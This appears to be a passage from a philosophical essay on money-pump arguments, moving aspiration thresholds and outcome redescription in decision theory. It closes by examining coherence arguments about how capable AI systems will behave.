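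A falling threshold can produce a loss that does meet his definition. Suppose the agent holds G with a threshold of 15, and expects the threshold to fall to 10 overnight after a run of poor results. Tomorrow the trader will offer a sure 10 for G. Today the agent values a sure 10 at 0.10, but knows it will accept tomorrow. The trader will agree not to come for a fee of 1. G minus 1 is worth 0.60, so the agent pays. It could have kept G without paying by refusing both offers. An agent with the preference u would refuse to pay the fee and take the sure 10 tomorrow, when that 10 will be worth 1.10.

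So foresight doesn't always protect an agent with changing preferences. It protected the agent in the original example only because the trader had nothing to sell that would bind the agent's later self. An agent with u is safe from this because it would make the same comparison tomorrow as today, so it never pays to bind its later self.

An agent that cares about histories can still end up paying a trader who controls its threshold. Suppose it holds a sure 12 under a threshold of 10, and the trader threatens to raise the threshold to 15. The agent will pay 2 to prevent this, because a sure 10 that meets its threshold is worth 1.10 to it, while a sure 12 that doesn't is worth 0.12. This is closer to extortion than to a money pump, because an agent that refused to pay would keep its money but no longer meet its threshold, which it also cares about.

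The agent's loss in the blocking example is not an argument against violating the axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps assume that preferences stay constant throughout, and this agent's preferences change with the swap. To show that the agent is irrational, one would need a further requirement on how preferences may change over time.

This limits the effect of Gustafsson's rule for individuating outcomes. If rationality requires indifference between a sure 10 under a threshold of 10 and a sure 10 under a threshold of 15, the agent can't rationally have the preference u, which rules out the fixed-preference reading. But then the agent's preferences over sums of money change, and the pumps for circular preferences don't apply to it either, because it never has the whole circle of preferences at once.

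### Stability over time

Some people think a money pump proves nothing if a person's circumstances change along the way. A man who pays a shop every spring to exchange his skis for a surfboard, and pays again every autumn to reverse the exchange, ends each year with the same skis and less money. Nobody would call him exploited, because he has had a summer of surfing. The agent with a moving threshold might likewise say that the sure 10 was good enough when it made the first trade but not later.

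The comparison works only if the agent benefited from holding the sure 10. If it lived comfortably within its means for a month before its standards rose, it resembles the skier. In the trader example, though, the trader pays out only after trading ends, so the agent has paid 2 for a sum it never received or enjoyed.

Transitive preferences protect people from money pumps only if people also stick to them. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, treats preferences between whole options as a way of summing up people's desires about particular features of those options. When the desires are vague or conflict, several rankings may sum them up equally well. Someone looking for a flat might at first rank apartment C above B and B above A, and so move from A to B to C. Later they might rank A highest, even after a $25 fee, and pay the rental agency to go back. They are then back at A and $25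 poorer, although both rankings are transitive and fit their desires.

Circular preferences can be harmless if they change at the right moment. Thoma uses a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a person can keep turning up a device that causes pain. Each step brings more money and hardly any more pain, so the person always prefers the next setting. But they would rather have the first setting than the last, which is torture. They can avoid disaster by becoming disposed to stay at setting 300 when they reach it. Their other preferences can stay circular. A permanent ranking with 300 at the top would also stop them from moving from 300 to 301 on another day, when that step wouldn't lead to anything worse.

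Thoma concludes that money pumps give people a reason to have transitive preferences only if they also want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time. This wish is fairly common, and people may like having settled how they trade one thing off against another. But if rationality is only about taking good means to one's ends, it can't require anyone to have this wish. Thoma argues that the same is true of the part of expected utility theory that deals with risk. For people who don't have the wish, practical rationality permits more than the axioms do.

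An agent with an adaptation rule changes its dispositions towards sums of money after every good or bad result, so it seems unlikely to have a strong desire to keep them stable. On Thoma's view, it then has no general duty to choose as if it had a single ranking of those sums. It does have a reason not to pay 2 for nothing, but a narrow policy would be enough to prevent that, such as never buying something back on the day it sold it. However, an agent with the preference u has entirely stable dispositions towards pairs of result and threshold, even though its choices between sums keep changing. It could therefore have a strong desire for stability and still have a moving threshold.

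Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, considers how someone might keep circular preferences and still avoid exploitation. They would judge a whole series of choices by where it leads, and never knowingly end up with a covered option. One option covers another if the person prefers it both to the other and to everything they prefer the other to. For the academic, the full professorship covers the full professorship minus $20, so the academic may end up with any of the three contracts but may not pay the dean. Following this rule sometimes means choosing the less preferred of two options. Gustafsson considers a related approach and replies that the argument for paying the dean still holds at each step for a person who chooses rationally at that step.

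Thoma also discusses the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's principle that it is irrational to make a series of choices that leads to one option when another was available that differed only by being better in some respect. The agent that pays to block the trader's offer is irrational by this principle, because the sure 10 it ends up with differs from the sure 11 only in being a smaller sum. The threshold is 15 either way. Gustafsson's definition, however, doesn't count that agent as exploited. His case of the endless offers is a problem for Andreou's principle if the principle applies without limit, because wherever you stop, one more dollar was available. But the trader makes only two offers, and the agent could have had the sure 11 by refusing the last one.

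## Models of choice that build past results into utility

The preference u(x, a) protects an agent from some losses that an agent with changing preferences would suffer, but a utility function that merely copies the agent's policy would do the same. So u is a better defence of a moving threshold only if it rules something out. The rules of Broome, Dreier and Pettit don't test for this, since they only settle whether two outcomes may count as different. Baccelli and Mongin propose a different test, in which the redescription is developed into a full theory of choice to see what happens to the axiom.

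### From a label to a theory

In a theoretical expansion, we take the feature used in the redescription, such as regret, and find or build a theory of how it affects every outcome of every option. Then we check whether the theory implies the puzzling choices and whether it still satisfies the axiom.

The test is meant to address both the complaint that a rescued axiom often applies to nothing and Baccelli and Mongin's objection that redescriptions tend to ignore existing research. Decision theorists had worked out several theories of regret by the 1980s, yet philosophers went on adding the words "with regret" to a single prize. Baccelli and Mongin compare this to answering a failed prediction in science by saying that the law doesn't cover the conditions of the experiment, which may be true but leaves the result unexplained.

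Sen's polite guest partly passes this test. In Bossert and Suzumura's theory, a norm forbids some options and the person chooses among the rest, and most of the standard theory of choice still holds. But manners forbid the guest from taking the larger piece on the small plate, so contraction consistency, restated to cover only permitted options, again does not apply. Baigent and Gaertner instead found conditions that characterise the rule "never choose the uniquely largest", and these are close to the usual consistency conditions. Baccelli and Mongin consider that result too specialised to help much, but it does show that a rule of manners can have testable content.

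### Regret keeps the axiom and disappointment keeps the paradox

Allais would play safe when balls 12–100 pay 100 million francs under either option, and take the risk when they pay nothing. A person who minimises their maximum regret makes the same choice both times, as an earlier section showed. More sophisticated theories, which average the regrets instead, also predict the same choice both times. Regret compares what two options pay on the same ball, and balls 12–100 pay the same under both options, so they cause no regret whether the common payment is 100 million or zero. Any theory built on such comparisons satisfies the sure-thing principle and rules out Allais's choices.

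Loomes and Sugden's regret theory of 1982 seems to be an exception only because it assumes that each option has its own separate draw. In the second choice, there is then a probability of 0.89 × 0.10, or about 9 per cent, that the safe option pays nothing while the risky option pays 500. With a single urn this can't happen, because the balls that pay 500 under the risky option pay 100 under the safe one. Fear of this large regret can push a person towards the risky option, but only because the two options no longer depend on the same draw.

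Disappointment compares a prize with what the same option might have paid. Baccelli and Mongin use a simplified criterion of David Bell's, in which a prize x from an option with an average prize E is worth

u(x) − d(E − x)

where d is the cost of falling short of the average. They then judge each option by the worst value it can deliver, and conclude that the person makes Allais's choices. Their own figures don't support this. In the second choice the worst value is u(0) − d(11) for the safe option and u(0) − d(50) for the risky one. A shortfall of 50 hurts more than a shortfall of 11, so a person this cautious would play safe again.

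The criterion produces Allais's choices if the person averages the values. This happens, for example, when prizes of 0, 100 and 500 are worth 0, 1 and 1.2, a shortfall of 139 reduces value by 2, and shortfalls of 50 or less have no effect.

| Option | Average prize | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First choice, risky | 139 | 1.2 | −2 | 1 | 0.99 |
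| Second choice, safe | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Second choice, risky | 50 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

This person chooses the safe option first and the risky one second, which violates the sure-thing principle. Lowering the common payment on balls 12–100 raises the value of drawing ball 11 under the risky option from −2 to 0, and this reverses the preference. Disappointment theory therefore produces the Allais paradox by violating the principle, while regret theory keeps the principle and does not produce the paradox.

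The more recent *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) makes a similar trade-off. It values prizes as gains and losses around a reference point that depends on the choice problem. For some utility functions, this yields Allais's choices without distorting probabilities. But it replaces independence with a weaker axiom, which holds only when the mixtures have the same reference point and no prize moves from the gains to the losses.

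Baccelli and Mongin think one redescription comes close to passing. It concerns a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's, which they simplify. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow in an unknown mix. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair, so this too violates the sure-thing principle. The redescription separates uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball is drawn. The person works out the chance of winning for each possible mix, adjusts it for caution, and then averages the adjusted values across the mixes. If the four ways of colouring the two unknown balls are equally likely and the adjustment is a square root, red scores 0.58 against 0.49 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 0.82 against 0.80 for "red or yellow".

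The theory therefore implies Ellsberg's choices, while the sure-thing principle still restricts choices within each of the two kinds of uncertainty, though not across them. Baccelli and Mongin attribute this to redescribing the whole problem and slightly revising the principle, rather than only relabelling the prizes.

The puzzling behaviour is that the agent switches from a sure 10 to the gamble G, which pays 22 or nothing at even odds, when its threshold rises from 10 to 15. A successful theory should imply this switch while still allowing the axioms to rule out some patterns of choice.

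### Thresholds as reference points

A fixed threshold creates no conflict. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to an expected utility model, and find that the result is equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the threshold. The function in the running example has this form. With a threshold of a, a gamble is worth the probability of getting at least a, plus 0.01 times its average payment.

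An agent with this function and a threshold of 10 would swap a sure 9 for an even chance of 8 or 10, but wouldn't swap a sure 10 for an even chance of 9 or 11. *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* treats such a reversal in attitude to risk around a reference point as the mark of caring about success, and does so within standard expected utility theory.

The reference point can move in the theory of Sugden (2003), in *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility*. An option f now has a value only from the standpoint of a reference act h, which may itself be a gamble. As Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008), in *Third-generation prospect theory*, restate it, the value is

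V(f, h) = Σ π(s) · v(f(s), h(s))

Here π(s) is the probability of state s, f(s) is what the option pays in that state, and h(s) is the reference amount in the same state. The function v is zero when the two amounts are equal and rises as f(s) rises. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which v does not depend on h.

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the formula with a lottery of 100 tickets and a prize of £100. The owner of ticket 1 can swap it for ticket 2. The swap brings a gain of £100 if ticket 2 wins and a loss of £100 if ticket 1 wins. If losses count double, the swap is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = −1, so the owner refuses. Bar-Hillel and Neter found in 1996 that people typically refuse such swaps, even when offered a small payment. An expected-utility maximiser who cared only about money would be indifferent, because both tickets give the same chance of the same prize.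 The refusal fits expected utility only if each outcome includes what the owner would otherwise have had.

The theory still rules out many patterns of choice. If two options have the same outcome in some state, that state adds the same amount to both values, so the sure-thing principle holds while the reference act stays fixed. Nobody can make Allais's choices under that condition. Anyone using the theory to explain them has to say what changed the reference act between the two choices.

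To apply the formula to a threshold, let h pay a in every state, and set v(x, a) equal to u(x, a) minus the value of exactly meeting the threshold. The subtraction changes no ranking at a given threshold, so the formula still implies the switch from the sure 10 to G. But Sugden's theory ranks options only from a given reference point. It doesn't compare a sure 10 under a threshold of 10 with a sure 10 under a threshold of 15, so it fits the changing-preference reading at least as well as the fixed one. Expected utility holds over money at each threshold, but extending it to pairs of money and threshold requires adding comparisons across thresholds.

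In *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences*, Bleichrodt (2009) gives testable axioms for a similar model. Bleichrodt finds the model "too general to yield predictions" if the agent's probabilities and utilities may change with every reference act. An extra axiom prevents this by linking choices made from different reference acts, which the other axioms leave unconnected. Suppose that both options and the reference act pay 5 in some state, and that the agent is indifferent between the options. If all three pay 50 in that state instead, the agent must still be indifferent.

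Bleichrodt's model also drops the assumption that preferences are complete. Often the agent can keep its reference act, and then it never has to choose between two options that are both worse than that act. No observation could reveal a preference between them, so the model doesn't assume one.

A narrower version of Sugden's theory gives each amount a level of satisfaction and makes v depend only on the difference between two levels. Sugden shows that, with some weak additional assumptions, this version excludes cycles of choice. For example, if the reference act is whatever the agent holds and losses of satisfaction count double, the agent accepts only swaps that raise expected satisfaction. Expected satisfaction can't rise at every step of a cycle, so this agent would never pay to give up G and then pay to get it back. The agent in the trader example did so because its threshold rose to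 15 while it held 10.

### Habits and how to compensate for them

Sugden's formula takes the reference act as given, whereas a moving threshold comes from the agent's own past. Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, gives axioms for people who judge what they consume against what they are used to. In period t, a person with habit a(t) consumes c(t), and the whole stream is worth

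Σ δᵗ · u(c(t) − a(t)), where a(t) = λ₁c(t−1) + λ₂c(t−2) + …

The factor δ discounts later periods. The weights λ are positive, add up to at most 1, and shrink geometrically for older results. A threshold that averages its old value with each new result is one example, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

The axioms rest on the idea of weaning someone from a habit by compensating them. Suppose the weights are ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, and a person's habit is 14 instead of 10. They need an extra 4 now to make up for the higher habit. That extra consumption feeds the habit, so the gap next period is still 3 and they need an extra 3, then 2.25, and so on towards zero. The axioms require that, with these extra amounts, the person ranks all streams as they would with a habit of 10. If they ranked two streams one way with a habit of 10, and the opposite way with a habit of 14 and full compensation, no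 version of the formula would fit them.

Rozen distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from habits that persist. The running-average threshold persists by the same arithmetic, because its weights add up to exactly 1. An agent whose threshold is 4 higher therefore needs an extra 4 in every period from then on.

An additional axiom, which Rozen uses in the *Supplement to "Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation"* (2010), requires people to prefer a stream that provides a little more consumption in every period. This preference isn't obvious, because the extra consumption also raises the habit. With habit weights of ¼, ⅛ and so on, an extra 1 in every period leaves the person better off by 1 at first, then by 0.75, then by 0.625, but never by less than 0.5. The axiom does not require people to prefer a one-time increase, which adds 1 today but makes every later period seem slightly worse.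 *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise notes that, with habits, the same future consumption may be worth less to someone who consumes more today.

These models keep the rule that the value of a stream is a sum in which each period counts separately. The rule fails for plain amounts of money, as the threshold agent shows. If every plan begins with a payment of 10, the agent's threshold stays at 10 and the agent prefers a sure 10 to G. If every plan begins with 20, the threshold rises to 15 and the agent prefers G. Changing the opening payment reverses the choice even though the payment is the same in every plan, much as changing the common payment on balls 12–100 does for a person who fears disappointment.

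The rule holds for amounts above the habit. It can also be applied, because compensation can give people with different pasts the same amounts above their habits. Rozen's model therefore does better on Baccelli and Mongin's test than regret or disappointment. However, its formula ranks streams that involve no chance, so independence would have to come from further axioms. The function u(x, a) doesn't quite fit Rozen's form. Success depends only on x − a, but the small term 0.01x doesn't, and u has a jump, which Rozen's period utility does not.

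### Remembering only good and bad

In Dillenberger and Rozen's *History-dependent risk attitude* (2015), a person's past results affect their attitude to risk. The person evaluates a gamble with several stages by working back from the last stage, replacing each later gamble with the sure amount they consider equally good. A threshold rule classifies each result as elating or disappointing, and the person's attitude to the next gamble depends on the sequence of these labels.

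Dillenberger and Rozen prove that their model holds exactly when people are more averse to risk after a disappointment than after an elation and are affected most by early results. So the model can't fit a person who grows bolder after disappointments, or one who reacts more to the latest result than to the first.

The second restriction conflicts with a running-average threshold, which gives the latest result the most weight. For example, an agent starts with a threshold of 12 and values results by u. If it gets 20 and then 10, its threshold rises to 16 and then falls to 13. If it gets 10 and then 20, its threshold falls to 11 and then rises to 15.5. It then makes a last choice between a sure 14 and G. With a threshold of 13, it takes the sure 14, which is worth 1.14, over G, which is worth 0.61. With a threshold of 15.5, it takes G, because the sure 14 is worth only 0.14. This agent is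 bolder when the success comes last, whereas a person in Dillenberger and Rozen's model is bolder when the success comes before the disappointment, so an experiment could distinguish the two models.

Their approach also departs further from expected utility. Suppose a person counts 20 or more as elating and doesn't mind risk at first, but after a disappointment values gambles by the average square root of the prize. A coin pays 40 on heads, and on tails leads to an even chance of 16 or nothing. The tails branch has an average square root of 2, so it is worth a sure 4. The whole gamble is therefore worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 4 = 22. A single draw with the same overall odds, ½ for 40, ¼ for 16 and ¼ for nothing, is worth 24.

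Each prize has the same probability in both gambles and falls on the same side of the threshold. Expected utility over pairs of prize and label would have to value the two gambles equally, so it fails here even on the enlarged outcomes. Recording when the person learns the result wouldn't fix this. As the chance of 16 on the tails branch rises from ¼ to ½ to ¾, the value of that branch rises from 1 to 4 to 9, but expected utility would require equal increases. The person maximises expected utility only within a stage, once the earlier results are known.

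### Outcomes that can come up again

Although these models differ much in other ways, in each of them people with different pasts can end up in the same position. In Sugden's theory they share a reference act. In Rozen's they have the same habit, or compensation makes up the difference, and in Dillenberger and Rozen's they have the same sequence of labels. This suggests that the axioms exclude some possible behaviour if an agent can reach the same pair (x, a) by different routes, but none if every history has its own label. This criterion is an inference from the models and not a theorem in any of them.

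The first half holds because expected utility gives each lottery over pairs a single value. The same offer amounts to the same lotteries after any two histories that lead to the same threshold, so the agent can't strictly prefer one option after the first history and the other option after the second. The second half holds because a label that records the whole history also records the offers and the agent's answers, so a utility function can reproduce the agent's policy. If the label recorded only past results, the axioms would still limit what the agent could choose from different offers made after the same results.

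An observer also has to know the threshold without inferring it from the choice it is supposed to explain. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe an axiomatization as a theorem that links a decision rule to data that are presumably observable. The pair (x, a) meets this standard if an adaptation rule determines the threshold a from past results. If the observer may instead pick whatever threshold makes the latest choice look sensible, assigning the same pair to two choices doesn't show that the threshold was the same both times.

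u(x, a) can't fit the following pattern of choice. The agent starts each trial with a threshold of 12 and averages it with each new result. In the first trial it gets 14, which raises its threshold to 13. In the second it gets 20 and then 10, which raises its threshold to 16 and then lowers it to 13. Each trial ends with a choice between a sure 14 and G, with the result judged against the threshold of 13. The agent takes the sure 14 in the first trial and G in the second, and each time it would pay a small fee for its choice, so it isn't indifferent.

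The function u predicts that the agent will take the sure 14 both times. No other function of x and a would do better, because the two trials offer identical pairs with identical probabilities. Here u excludes more than the axioms do, since an agent that took G both times would contradict u but could still have a coherent preference over pairs.

A defender could say that a bad last result makes the agent want to win back what it missed, and so include the last result in the description of the outcome. That fits both trials and predicts that the agent will choose G again after results of 12, 20 and 10, which also take the threshold to 13 and end on a 10. If the agent takes the sure 14 instead, the defender will have to add something else, perhaps the number of results so far, and each addition leaves fewer histories that count as the same.

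## What redescription does to coherence arguments about AI

An influential argument about AI uses the axioms of expected utility theory to predict how very capable systems will behave. But any behaviour satisfies the axioms if we describe outcomes in enough detail, which is a problem for this argument.

### From exploitation to a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wrote Arbital's introduction to money pumps, is the argument's best-known defender. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes his summary, in which he argues that an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes do worse, by its own standards, than it could have. If a better alternative is easy to compute, he argues, strong and general enough optimisation will find it and get rid of the bad behaviour. He concludes that we should expect to be unable to predict any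 particular violation by an agent optimised this way.

The general claim in Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy.

An AI system that gives up the gamble G for a sure sum and then pays to get G back looks very much like a case of this. If Yudkowsky is right, we shouldn't expect a highly capable system to behave this way. But developers could remove the behaviour either by holding the threshold fixed or by letting it move and having the system plan for the movement, as an agent with the preference u(x, a) does.

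In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales divided the argument into three premises: violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable, AI as capable as humans will not be exploitable, and knowing that such a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three as stated but thinks their failures show what a better argument would need. Redescription bears most directly on the third premise.

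### Histories and snapshots

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses the fact that any policy maximises some utility function over histories. Its examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility under some function, and nobody can exploit either, but they don't seem to have goals in the ordinary sense. Shah allows that such an agent could even be intelligent, with an accurate model of the world that doesn't affect its actions.

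Shah agrees that nobody would want to build a superintelligent twitching robot, but the original argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what people want to build. He has since said that he expects people to build goal-directed systems. He objects to inferring goals from intelligence and the axioms alone.

The objection also applies to a common next step in the argument, the claim that maximising a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function scores each history 1 or 0, and its designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but maximising it does nothing terrible. Shah thinks the danger comes from a narrower class of functions that are wrong about some broad concept, such as what people value. He also expects explicitly represented utility functions to be fairly simple, and simple functions to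 produce goal-directed behaviour more often. The function u(x, a) is simple in this sense, and an agent that maximises it, unlike the twitching robot, will work to clear its threshold in new situations.

The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between lotteries it might be offered. Yudkowsky's argument is about what an agent does over a period, so it also needs a definition of coherent behaviour over time, and Ngo considers two.

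The stricter definition treats an outcome as a snapshot of the world at an instant. Each snapshot has a fixed value, to which the agent adds the expected value of the best course of action from there, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest total. An agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back to San Francisco violates this definition if it could have stayed where it was. The looser definition treats an entire history of the world as one outcome. The agent may then prefer histories in which it travels in a circle, and no behaviour is ever incoherent.

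Yudkowsky must have snapshots in mind, since he uses circular travel as an example of incoherence. But Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent to value snapshots, and that doing so would exclude some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot can show whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false.

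Defining preferences over snapshots of the world doesn't fully restore the charge of incoherence either, because the traveller returns to San Francisco a little older and perhaps sunburned, and the axioms allow an agent to care about such differences. Ngo would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, while admitting that the term is subjective. In a later note on the essay, Ngo stands by its general argument but is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful.

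Redescribing a moving threshold doesn't require the looser definition. If the system stores its threshold as a number, the snapshot includes both that number and the money the system holds, so the preference u over a final holding and a final threshold is a preference over snapshots. A defender of u can accept Yudkowsky's apparent restriction and still treat a sure 10 under a threshold of 10 as different from a sure 10 under a threshold of 15. To rule this out, a critic would have to exclude the agent's internal state from the snapshot.

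### A theorem about final states

Some defenders of coherence arguments think the objection about histories misses the point. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue that the question was always whether a utility function over some specific kind of thing fits a system, rather than one over anything at all. They choose the state of the world at a final time T and show that coherence is then a nontrivial requirement, without using traders or money pumps.

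Their setting leaves out chance. At each time the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. Nothing has value except the final state. The value of being in state s at an earlier time t is therefore the best that the agent can still reach:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t+1), taken over the states s′ that it can reach next

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose every state is reachable from every other, and the agent's policy is to always stay put. If this policy is optimal, then for any two states A and B, A must be at least as good as B, because the agent could move from A to B but stays. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A. The policy is therefore optimal only if all final states are equally good.

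The general proof extends this idea. If a policy chooses A over B from one state, and B over A from another state at the same time, A and B must have equal value at that time, and so must the final states they lead to. These equalities can be chained, so if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chain links every final state, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values all final states equally. Otherwise, one can group the final states of equal value, rank the groups by the policy's choices, and obtain values that make the policy optimal.

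The trader example fits this setting if we treat G as a final state. Suppose at each of two steps the agent can swap G for a sure 10, or the sure 10 for G, without a fee. As before, its threshold is 10 while it has G and rises to 15 once it has the sure 10, so it always swaps. At the last step, it would choose the sure 10 if it held G, and G if it held the sure 10. By the theorem, the policy is optimal only if G and the sure 10 are equally good.

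If the trader now charges a fee of 1 for each swap, in exchange for a sure 11 as in the original example, the agent's choices at the last step no longer conflict.

| What the final state includes | Choice if it still has G | Choice if it has the sure sum | Values that make the policy optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holding, with no fees | Sure 10 over G | G over sure 10 | Only equal values |
| The holding after fees | Sure 10 over G | G minus 2 over sure 10 | G = 0, sure 10 = 1, G minus 2 = 2 |
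| The holding and threshold, with no fees | Sure 10 at 15 over G at 10 | G at 15 over sure 10 at 15 | G at 10 = 0, sure 10 at 15 = 1, G at 15 = 2 |

So when there are fees, the theorem doesn't rule out paying to go back, because that policy is optimal for a function that ranks G minus 2 above G. That ranking is absurd if the agent likes money, but the theorem doesn't assume that it does. When the final state includes the threshold, the policy is again optimal for some values, such as those of an agent that prefers having a high threshold. It isn't optimal for u, which ranks G above a sure 10 when the threshold is 15.

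The version without fees also depends on a choice the agent never makes. The agent starts with G, swaps it for the sure 10 and swaps back. An agent that wanted to end up with G and didn't care about the sure 10 could do the same, since neither swap has a fee. The conflict appears only when we ask what the agent would have done if it had kept G at the first step.

Another reply to Shah is that preferences over histories are a less convincing defence once we know what a system would do in every situation, as we often can with software. In the example, this knowledge lets us find a conflict, but only because the same two final states are available from different starting points. If we counted each history as a separate outcome, we would find no conflict even with this knowledge.

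Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that arbitrary rewards along the way would make any policy optimal for some non-trivial values. They compare coherence to an electric field. Enough charges in the right places can produce any field, but a field in a vacuum has to satisfy much stricter laws. They think coherence similarly constrains an agent most when it acts to influence something far in the future.

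The theorem still falls far short of expected utility. It contains no probabilities, so it can't support the independence axiom. The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. The proof does extend to nearly optimal policies, where a conflict between two states shows that their values are close rather than exactly equal.

### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind AI safety researchers often invoke, which would state that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern links four axioms to a utility function but does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this constrains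 their beliefs, not their preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

That leaves money-pump arguments like Gustafsson's, which Thornley says rest on substantive assumptions that may be false of AI. Shah replied with a short theorem. Suppose the amount an agent would pay to move from one possible world to another depends only on the two worlds, and no series of moves back to the starting point costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it would have to receive money to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing the agent maximises expected utility.

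Shah's theorem doesn't rule out a moving threshold either. The amount the agent would pay to exchange a sure 10 for G depends on its threshold. If the description of a world leaves the threshold out, the agent doesn't meet the theorem's first condition. If the description includes it, G under a threshold of 15 differs from the world where the agent started, so the two trades don't form a cycle.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But the dollar may well make no difference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such a person could swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing something they like less than an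 option they have already turned down. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers, this rule never makes them act against a preference.

Gustafsson would object that the rule allows a person's choice to depend on an option they can no longer have. But the argument about AI is a prediction about what capable systems will do, and a capable AI might follow the rule even if he is right that doing so is irrational.

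An agent with a moving threshold could also understand itself as having preferential gaps. Its choices at each threshold don't determine how it compares meeting a low threshold with missing a high one, and perhaps it makes no such comparison. It would then have preferences between outcomes that share a threshold, and a gap between any two that don't. Such an agent could pay both of the trader's fees and lose nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't rank G minus 2 under a threshold of 15 below G under a threshold of 10.

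One more preference changes this. Suppose the agent minds losing 2 units whatever its threshold, and so prefers G with a threshold of 10 to G minus 2 with a threshold of 15. It already prefers G minus 2 to a sure 10 when its threshold is 15. By transitivity, it prefers its original G to every outcome the first trade could lead to, so it declines the trade. It avoids the loss without a complete ranking or a utility function, but only because it cares about losing money even when its threshold changes.

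### Pressure instead of proof

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's objection concerns the wrong question, because the axioms may be compatible with any behaviour and still make some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that fitting a utility function to an agent's behaviour doesn't make the agent coherent, because coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs.

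Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes it paid extra for. An observer could say that the assistant wanted this exact series of purchases, or that it likes prices with a large sum of prime factors. But if it really wants a good membership and more money for its user, and weighs the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

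The pressure to change can come from the system itself, from the people who build it, or from competition with more coherent systems. Grace expects a reformed system to resemble the original, but with less internal conflict. If it used to be indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it will probably pursue its goals more effectively.

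Pressure towards coherence alone doesn't determine how an agent with a moving threshold will change, or whether its threshold will keep moving. Suppose the agent that pays both fees notices the waste and changes to avoid it. It could fix its threshold at 10, take the sure sum and keep it. It could fix its threshold at 15 and keep G. Or it could adopt u and keep G, but its threshold would still move in response to other results. Each new agent is close to the old one and avoids the double fee.

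An agent that already has the preference u has no internal reason to change it. Grace concedes the same about a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, because its preferences are coherent. But the creature's owner may be less satisfied. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. The developer of a system with the preference u could have the same reason to change that preference, even though the system makes no mistake by its own standards.

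It remains unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold before a system reforms itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth the trouble. It must also respond by becoming more coherent, rather than by concluding that losing money is fine because each trade was an improvement. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution much longer.

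Bales gives more reasons to doubt that this pressure will make AI systems coherent. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are consistent, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Coherence also protects an agent only from losses caused by the structure of its preferences. A swindler can still deceive a coherent agent, and a better-informed trader can still profit at its expense. Maximising expected utility over very detailed outcomes takes an impractical amount of computation, so a system may have to use coarser descriptions that leave out things its preferences depend on. Bales expects at most a push towards approximate coherence, mainly in situations that the system is likely to meet.

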